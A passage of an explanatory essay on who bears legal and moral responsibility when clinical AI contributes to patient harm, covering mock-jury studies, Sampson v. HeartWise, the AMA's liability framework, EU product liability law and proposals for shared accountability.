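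AI could still reduce the number of successful claims against radiologists, because the results concern only misses that have already harmed someone, and AI should make those less common. Suppose again that a radiologist working alone misses 20 of 100 bleeds. If all 20 patients sued, and each claim succeeded as often as participants sided with the plaintiff, about 11 would win. Now suppose an AI flags 18 of the 20, and she finds 12 of those when she looks again. She still misses eight bleeds, six of them flagged, and about five of those eight patients would win. She would face fewer successful claims with the AI as long as its flags led her to at least four of the 18 bleeds.

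The radiologist might also protect herself by accepting every flag. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." He expects this to lead to extra tests and anxiety for patients. In the stroke case, patients could also miss a treatment. If half of the flags are false and the radiologist accepts them all, half of the flagged patients could be denied t-PA because of a bleed they do not have. The experiments did not include a lawsuit over a false alarm that a physician followed, so they may overstate how well agreeing with the AI protects physicians from liability.

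### The effect of reading the scan twice

The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested a way of working that might protect radiologists who disagree with AI. All 282 participants read about a brain bleed that the AI flagged but the radiologist missed. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, knowing about the flag. In the other, the radiologist read it without AI, then again after seeing the flag, and found no bleed either time.

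AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 106 of 142 participants (74.7%) sided with the plaintiff after a single reading, and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after a double reading. Penn State describes the single-reading group as almost 50% more likely to side with the plaintiff, but the figures above give about 41%. The double-reading share was close to the 56.3% for a radiologist with no AI in the first experiment, so reading twice seems to have removed most of the added liability risk from disagreeing with the AI.

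The researchers changed two things at once in the second version, where the radiologist looked at the scan twice and formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. Participants may have rewarded the extra effort, the independent judgement or both. If the independent judgement matters, many radiologists already do what is needed, as those in the US hospital did. If the second look matters, radiologists need more time, which the hospital's breast radiologists did not have.

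The second reading did not help the hypothetical patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed again. The jurors had to judge the radiologist's care and not the result, so this isn't a flaw in their reasoning. But a hospital could adopt double reading to impress juries without checking whether it finds more bleeds. A radiologist who failed to look again may also have breached the standard of care without causing the harm, if a second look would not have revealed the bleed.

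In both experiments, people read a short description and answered alone, without hearing from lawyers or deliberating as a jury, so the percentages are poor predictions of how many real patients would win. The differences between versions are more informative because participants were randomly assigned to them.

### Unusual advice about treatment

Bernstein's cases involved radiologists interpreting scans. Tobia and colleagues had earlier studied treatment decisions, where physicians can also fear that following an AI means departing from standard care. In March 2020 they recruited a representative sample of about 2,000 US adults, of whom 1,356 passed the comprehension checks. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg. The physician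 either accepted the recommendation or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made that decision.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts have no lay juries in these cases and rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Higher ratings in the table mean that participants judged the decision more reasonable.

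| Dose given and AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Americans gave physicians credit both for keeping to standard care and for following the AI. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, a physician gained no protection by giving the standard dose instead. This finding goes against other legal scholars' warning that malpractice law would discourage physicians from accepting unusual but useful advice. It agrees with Bernstein's results, in which people judged physicians more harshly for rejecting an AI that turned out to be right.

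Tacconelli and colleagues stress that the American pattern has lasted, but it has become much weaker. The AI's support raised the rating of either dose by about 1.2 points in 2020 and about 0.4 in 2023. Americans may have grown less impressed by AI, or the later sample may have differed in some other way. German physicians were more lenient than the public, and rated a colleague who gave an unusual dose on the AI's advice as highly as one who gave the standard dose on its advice. A physician on trial in Germany might therefore have less to fear from following unusual advice, though the physicians in the study worked at university hospitals and may not be typical of court experts.

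Tobia and colleagues point out that a physician's legal risk depends on how likely the patient is to be harmed, as well as on what jurors would think of the decision. A physician who is confident that an AI's recommended dose is dangerous should refuse it, even if following the AI would look better in court, because a patient who isn't harmed has nothing to sue over.

### What the record should contain

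A physician who had a good reason to overrule an AI may have to prove it years later. Berz recommends recording the AI's output and how the physician came to accept, modify or reject it. For the stroke patient, a full record might look like this:

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Program and version | Bleed detector, version 4.2 |
| What it analysed | Today's CT scan only |
| Physician's view before seeing the output | 14:06, no bleed |
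| Output as displayed | 14:07, possible bleed on the left side |
| How the physician checked it | Second reading; comparison with a scan from 2023 |
| Conclusion and reason | No bleed; the bright spot is calcium, unchanged since 2023 |
| Whom the physician told | Emergency physician, 14:12, including the AI's flag |

The version number allows an expert to run the same program again. The entry about what the AI analysed shows that the radiologist had evidence the AI lacked. Her first reading shows that she reached her own view, which may be what persuaded the mock jurors. Software can fill in most of these lines, so she only needs to write down how she checked the flag and why she rejected it. As with second opinions, a department should also require this record for a sample of cases where the radiologist agrees with the AI, so that agreeing isn't just a way to avoid extra work.

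Physicians may worry that a recorded flag will help the patient's lawyer, and the experiments suggest that they are right. But deleting the flag could hurt their defence more, because English courts can draw an adverse inference, counting missing evidence against the party who should have kept it. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co*, an employer had failed to make the noise measurements that the law required, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, however, the court refused to draw an inference from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it.

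Berz argues that courts can apply the same principles to AI, especially where a rule requires hospitals to keep records. The EU's AI Act will require users of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, once its rules apply to medical devices. Six months is short, because a patient with a missed cancer may not learn of it for years. Patients could also argue that the error is itself evidence of negligence, as lawyers do when a surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient. Berz doubts that this will often work, since even well-tested programs sometimes miss things and several parties share control over them.

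A log of outputs is less useful when the AI wrote the record. If an AI scribe left the breathless woman's flight from Australia out of her note, the log would contain the same incomplete note. If the company had deleted the recording of the visit under its ordinary policy and no rule required anyone to keep it, *Shawe-Lincoln* suggests that the court might not hold the missing recording against the physician.

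### When to tell the patient

English law requires physicians to tell patients about material risks, those that a reasonable person would consider significant. A physician who doesn't may be negligent if the patient would otherwise have chosen differently. Berz applies this rule to AI and concludes that patients are entitled to know when AI plays a meaningful part in their diagnosis or treatment, especially when it largely replaces a physician's judgement, creates new risks because it is opaque, or supplies expertise the physician lacks.

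By that test, a physician need not mention a program that measures the width of the heart. But a patient should know if a program screens their eyes and no specialist will look at the images, or if a general practitioner who cannot interpret a heart tracing relies on an AI to read it. The Swedish breast-screening method falls in between, because a radiologist reads every mammogram but those with a low AI score get no second reading. One sentence in the invitation letter could explain this, and it seems worth including so that women know how the clinic reached its all-clear.

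Patients do not need a detailed explanation of how the model works, and Berz warns that too much detail can obscure the choice they have to make. But if a program is known to be less accurate for a group the patient belongs to, the physician may have to say so. Berz thinks this duty may not apply if nobody has tested the program in that group and no weakness is known, which gives developers a reason not to look for weaknesses. However, Berz also says it could be negligent to use a program on a group for which nobody has validated it, so hospitals should have a reason to ask for the tests.

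Telling patients that a physician and an AI disagree can affect what they do next. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine that a lung scan had found a small nodule. When the radiologist and the AI both put the risk of cancer at 1–2% and advised another scan in six months, 63.3% chose to wait. When the AI put the risk at 5–15% and advised more imaging immediately, while the radiologist still advised waiting, 47.9% chose to wait. Participants in that group also rated the radiologist lower. Participants did not rate radiologists lower for advising more testing than the AI.

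People who hear that their risk may be several times higher have a fair reason to want another test, so their reaction does not show that physicians should keep the disagreement from patients. The participants learned that the radiologist and the AI had measured the nodule at 7 mm and 9 mm, but not why they differed. A radiologist who can explain the difference, for example by showing that the AI included part of a blood vessel, gives the patient a better basis for deciding whether to wait.

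## Who answers for harm from a hybrid decision

Even if a court finds that a physician took reasonable care, an injured patient may have a claim against the company that made the AI or the hospital that chose it. American courts have decided few such cases. One of the closest is *Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023), although the software involved was much simpler than today's AI.

### A normal report and a fatal heart condition

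In August 2015, Josh Sampson, aged 29, had his heart checked at Isaac Health, a family clinic in Albertville, Alabama. His father had died the previous December of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic licensed its screening programme from HeartWise, a company in Texas. According to the Alabama Supreme Court's opinion in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, published on Justia, clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into the company's software. The software applied a set of screening rules and produced a report that marked each result "normal" or "abnormal", and no physician at HeartWise reviewed the data.

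The report marked the ultrasound scan of Sampson's heart as normal. The scan covered only the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber. Jeffrey Saylor, a physician who co-owned the clinic, testified that its sonographer had taken the measurements and that nobody interpreted the images before Sampson died. Saylor had read the heart tracing himself and found it normal, but a cardiologist who testified for the family thought it was too poor to interpret. In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and, according to his mother, told him in effect that he had "a clean bill of health". He collapsed and died 17 days later. The autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital disease that thickens the heart muscle.

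### What the court decided

Sampson's widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two physicians. The trial court ruled for all of them without a trial, and she appealed. The negligence claim against HeartWise failed partly because its licensing agreement said that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". Bettelheim gives only this reason, writing that the developer escaped liability because the agreement left final medical decisions to doctors.

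Under the agreement, HeartWise had to enter the measurements correctly and supply software with accurate rules, while the physicians had to interpret scans, make diagnoses and refer patients to specialists. The widow accused HeartWise of failing at the physicians' tasks. She neither alleged nor had evidence that it had entered a wrong number or used inaccurate rules. Her own experts did not blame the software. The cardiologist said the programme suited people in their fifties and criticised the clinic for putting a 29-year-old through it. The court added that she was alleging errors of medical care, which a separate Alabama statute governs, and she had conceded that this statute did not apply to HeartWise.

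The court therefore did not decide that a contract can protect a developer whose software is faulty. It agreed with the widow that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, so a claim about inaccurate rules might have succeeded if there had been evidence for it. It also revived her fraud claim against HeartWise, because a jury could conclude that the company's website had helped persuade Sampson to have the tests. The court sent her negligence claims against the clinic and the physicians back to the trial court because those defendants had never asked for a ruling on them, so the opinion does not settle whether the physicians were negligent.

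In its brief, HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray and called it "a tool for doctors to assist them in evaluating their patients". This uses the instrumental view as a legal defence, because it makes the physician responsible for any mistake of judgement. The comparison would be fairer if someone had looked at the ultrasound images, as a physician looks at an X-ray. According to Saylor, nobody did, which would make the software's label part of the justification for the all-clear. That does not show that HeartWise was at fault, because the clinic had the images and could have checked them.

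### An injury with three contributors

The experts blamed the clinic in Sampson's case, but many injuries will have several contributors. An invented example of such an injury helps test the proposals for dividing responsibility.

Suppose the breathless 68-year-old woman goes to an emergency department that requires its physicians to use a diagnostic program. The developer's tests showed that the program misses one in ten clots overall but three in ten in patients with swollen ankles. The developer gave only the overall figure in the program's instructions. The hospital allows about ten minutes per patient and never connected the program to the waiting-room questionnaire, in which the woman had mentioned her flight from Australia. The program displays "heart failure likely, clot unlikely". Her physician agrees, does not ask about travel, and sends her home with tablets. The clot permanently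 damages her heart and lungs.

An agreement like HeartWise's would give the developer only partial protection. If the woman accused the developer of misdiagnosing her, it could reply that diagnosis was the physician's job. She would have a stronger claim that the developer sold the program without disclosing a weakness it knew about. But she would struggle to learn of the weakness, because the test results are in the developer's files.

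### What the American Medical Association wants

The AMA published a framework for such cases on 29 October 2026. Muoio (2026), in *Who’s responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?*, notes that it builds on the association's recent guidance on how organisations should use and govern clinical AI. The framework gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the framework's main argument that physicians should not have to protect patients from harm by AI when they do not control much of its development and deployment.

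*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which are promises to cover someone else's losses. If a hospital has promised to cover the developer's losses, the hospital pays even when a patient wins a case against the developer, so the developer has less reason to fix the program. A developer can also make the promise, as Doctronic did in Utah when it agreed to protect the state from claims.

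In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance. When an organisation requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants the hospitals, health systems, insurers and technology vendors involved to be responsible for harmful errors. In an earlier statement on the White House's AI action plan, the AMA had already asked for limits on physicians' liability for AI errors, and said that worries about liability made physicians hesitant to adopt AI.

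In the invented case, the hospital would answer for requiring the program and failing to connect the questionnaire, and the developer would answer for the missing figure. This division is sensible because each would answer for something it could have changed. The physician's protection is harder to justify. Asking a breathless patient about recent travel is an ordinary part of taking a history. If a physician working alone would be negligent for not asking, having a program should not excuse the omission.

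The phrase "as intended" could also protect physicians less than the AMA hopes, because the developer writes the instructions. If they require the physician to verify every output, a physician who accepts one without checking has not used the program as intended. A developer could easily add that requirement, even if it knew that physicians had no time to comply. A law of this kind would need to account for whether the intended use was realistic.

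The AMA's position also has to fit its view of AI. AMA's *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor* distinguishes AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine, and AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* answers "Not AI". The AMA can consistently hold that AI is only a tool, that the judgement is the physician's, and that physicians should not answer for the result, just as a surgeon is not to blame when a sound-looking scalpel snaps because of a hidden flaw. But an AI's mistake is often easier to detect than a flaw in steel. The protection makes less sense the more easily the physician could have detected the error, for example by asking the patient one question.

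Hospitals reply that they want vendors to monitor AI, and device makers resist extra monitoring, but neither reply settles who should compensate a patient. The hospitals' argument that they cannot see inside the program is reasonable for the missing test result, but it does not explain why the questionnaire was unconnected.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. "You can't just hold the end user responsible," he said. *Sampson* gives his claim only limited support, because the surviving claim against the developer concerned its advertising, not its software.

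### Product liability in the European Union

Patients in the EU can also seek compensation under product liability law, which makes a manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless. The revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly includes software, and therefore AI. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to adopt it into national law. Earlier products remain under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software by itself was a product. But if an update substantially changes an older program after the deadline, the changed version can fall under the new rules.

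The patient has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. She does not have to show who at the company made a mistake, but proving a defect in a neural network could still be beyond most patients. A court can therefore order the company to disclose relevant evidence if her claim is plausible. In some situations the court must also presume part of her case.

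| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose |
| A defect | The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the harm |
| Causation | The product is defective and the harm is typical of that defect |
| A defect, causation or both | Proof is excessively difficult, especially for technical reasons, and the patient shows that what she cannot prove is likely |

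The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for example by showing that the physician would have sent the woman home whatever the program displayed.

These rules would help her greatly. The court could order the developer to hand over its tests, and would presume a defect if the developer refused. If the tests revealed the undisclosed weakness, she could argue that patients are entitled to expect better, or at least to expect their physicians to know about the weakness. A missed clot is the typical result of such a defect, so the court could then presume causation. The physician's failure to ask about travel would not reduce what the developer owed her, although the developer might recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The developer also could not use its contract with the hospital to limit its liability to her.

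Under the directive, a single missed clot does not prove a defect, because even a program that works as its developer promised will miss some. Courts will have to decide how many misses patients should expect, and for which patients. A developer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances.

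Medical care is a service, so negligence claims against physicians and hospitals stay under national law. But a hospital can count as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a program and puts the new version into service. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025. An injured patient may therefore find it easier to win against the developer than against the hospital, even when the hospital contributed more to the injury.

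### Why blame reaches the physician first

Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that the use of AI leaves physicians with an unfair share of the blame. The physician appears to be in control because they are the visible person who could have accepted or rejected the advice. People may even hold a physician more responsible after bad advice from an AI than after the same advice from a colleague. Physicians also have to know when to rely on a system and when to override it, with little help from the organisations that introduced it. Patil and colleagues want those organisations to take on more of that work.

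The mock jurors' harsher judgement of radiologists who overruled a correct AI fits this argument, though they judged only the radiologist, not the hospital or developer. How unfair the blame is depends on how much control the physician had. The physicians at Isaac Health had the ultrasound images, weeks until the follow-up visit, and the option of ordering a full scan. The emergency physician in the invented case had ten minutes and an accuracy figure that did not apply to patients like hers. It would be fair to blame her for not asking about the flight, but not for the rest, because she could not have discovered the program's weakness.

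A rule that the physician always makes the final decision can hide this difference. The rule gives her formal authority, which a developer can cite in court, without giving her the information or time to exercise that authority.

### Does part of the judgement mean part of the responsibility?

In the invented case, the program's "clot unlikely" is one of the grounds for sending the woman home. The program is therefore epistemically constitutive of the judgement in the weaker sense. It is tempting to conclude that it shares responsibility:

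1. The program's output is part of what justifies the judgement.
2. Whatever supplies part of the justification shares responsibility for the judgement.
3. Therefore the program shares responsibility.

The second step is wrong, because supplying a ground for a judgement does not by itself make anyone or anything responsible. If a faulty speed camera records a car at 90 kilometres an hour, its reading may be the only ground for a fine, but nobody thinks the camera should answer for the mistake. A witness who lies to convict someone is responsible because they knew the truth and could have told it.

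Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues argue in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (2026) that a moral agent has to understand moral norms, act consciously and assume responsibility, and that AI does none of these. They add that a clinician has to justify applying general knowledge to a particular person, respond to that person's suffering, and use practical wisdom to decide what should be done. They regard the sentences a language model can produce about ethics as imitation of moral reasoning.

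Their conclusion is right for present systems, but consciousness is probably not necessary for every kind of responsibility. Companies are probably not conscious, yet courts hold them liable. A company can answer for harm because it has people who can explain its decisions, money to pay compensation, and the power to change what it does. A diagnostic program has no money of its own, and other people decide whether to correct it. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a legal status for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which might have made them liable for damage. If the law gave a diagnostic program such a status and required it to be insured, the developer or the hospital would still have to pay the premiums, and nobody new would be able to prevent further injuries.

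Even if AI bears no responsibility, the physician does not necessarily bear all of it. Omeljančiuk and colleagues describe a "responsibility gap" that arises when clinicians rely on algorithms they cannot verify, making it unclear whether clinicians or developers should answer for harm. They propose "meaningful human control", under which clinicians keep real authority over the system's output. Their requirements include a ban on forced automation, outputs that people can trace and explain, and openness with patients.

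Such control would have helped the emergency physician, particularly if it had brought her more time, but it cannot fill the gap by itself. Even with full authority to overrule the program, she could still have been unaware of the weak test result. The people who knew about it were at the developer. Because the program's output was a ground for the decision, they have to answer for how they tested and described the program. The constitutive claim matters for accountability because it helps identify the people behind each ground.

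### Treating physician and AI as one unit

Aiersilan instead proposes a standard of care that treats the physician and the AI together as the "singular responsible diagnostic entity". The reason is that three areas of law overlap when the two diagnose together. Malpractice law concerns the physician's care, vicarious liability makes a hospital answer for its staff, and product liability covers defective software. An injured patient may have to work out which of them applies before anyone has explained what went wrong.

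Under the proposal, the AI ranks possible diagnoses. The physician, who also has direct access to the original data, must assess the ranking and give a reason for agreeing with the AI or overriding it. Aiersilan also wants insurers to pay for the time this takes, and hospitals to protect clinicians from liability when they critically override a flawed recommendation.

These are good working practices. In the invented case, a physician who had to justify "clot unlikely" might have thought to ask about travel. Paying for the extra time would also address a problem that most rules on human review ignore. But treating the physician and AI as a single unit is less useful for assigning responsibility. A court could find that the unit missed the clot, but only the physician in it has money to pay damages. The unit excludes the hospital, which left the questionnaire unconnected, and it includes the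 developer's program but not the developer.

The proposal is also less radical than its central phrase suggests. Aiersilan leaves "formal moral responsibility" with the physician, who remains the final authority on what the AI's output means. If the physician holds all the moral responsibility for the unit, she may have to answer for the AI's mistakes as well as her own, which would worsen the problem that Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers describe.

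### Joint accountability

*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) proposes sharing accountability among people. It builds on Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a hospital and a court. The actor has to explain and justify what it did, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Under this definition, producing an explanation does not make a program accountable, because the program has no obligation to give one and faces no consequences.

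Bagave and colleagues divide accountability into three levels. At the level of products, data suppliers answer for the data, developers for the model and clinicians for the treatment plan. At the level of processes, each organisation answers for how it did its work, which it can document with records and audits. At the level of the decision about the patient, they argue that the health professionals and the team that developed the AI should be jointly accountable.

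They argue that holding someone accountable requires that person to have control over the decision and enough understanding of it and its consequences. AI weakens both for the physician. Each organisation also answers to its own authorities, and no body oversees the whole system. This produces what they call the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute that each can blame another. They expect joint accountability to reduce scapegoating and encourage the parties to share information.

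The invented injury supports part of this. The program's weakness with swollen ankles and the unconnected questionnaire might each have done no harm alone. If the questionnaire had been connected, the flight would have pointed towards a clot. An inquiry that looked at each organisation separately could miss how the two failures combined, so the developer, hospital and physician should have to investigate the injury together.

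But the same two conditions count against making everyone accountable for the whole decision. The developer could not control whether the physician asked about travel, and the physician did not know the developer's test results. It makes more sense for each to answer for the part they controlled and understood. Bagave and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested their framework in practice and that how much accountability the parties could share depends on many factors. An injured patient would need a more definite answer, because a promise to avoid blame does not determine who pays for her care.

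### Dividing accountability without making the AI an agent

For the breathless woman's injury, a division by control might look like this.

| Who answers | For what | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Leaving the result for patients with swollen ankles out of the instructions | Warn every hospital that uses the program, and improve it |
| Hospital | Requiring the program, not connecting the questionnaire, allowing too little time | Connect it, and give physicians longer for uncertain cases |
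| Physician | Not asking about travel | Ask the next breathless patient |

The table has no row for the program. Its log is evidence of what the physician saw, and engineers can test the program to find out why it missed the clot, but the engineers, not the program, explain the result. Responsibility is divided the same way whether people call the program a tool or part of the judgement.

Dividing accountability does not settle who pays if one party cannot. Suppose a court sets the woman's damages at $300,000 and finds the developer 50% responsible, the hospital 30% and the physician 20%. If each owes only its own share and the developer has gone bankrupt without insurance, she loses $150,000. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the full amount from the hospital or the physician, and whoever pays can then try to recover the others' shares. This protects her better but can leave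 the hospital paying for the developer's mistake. Requiring AI companies to carry insurance, as the AMA demands, would reduce that risk.

She also needs someone to approach first. Bagave and colleagues point out that an AI system affects patients as a single entity, and they do not distinguish between the many organisations behind it. The woman may not even know that a program was involved. The hospital is in the best position to tell her, because it has her record, employs or supervises her physician and has a contract with the developer. It could take on a duty to investigate and explain without accepting all the blame for the injury. To do this, it would need access to the developer's test results after an injury, and it would have to negotiate that into the contract before buying the program.

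Sometimes a patient will be injured even though nobody did anything wrong. Suppose the developer had disclosed every result, the hospital had connected the questionnaire, and the physician had asked about travel, but the woman had forgotten the flight. The program and the physician could still both miss the clot. A negligence claim would fail, and a product liability claim probably would too if the program performed as well as patients could expect. Such injuries happened in medicine long before AI. A compensation fund could pay for them without finding anyone at fault, but developers and hospitals would still need to record them.
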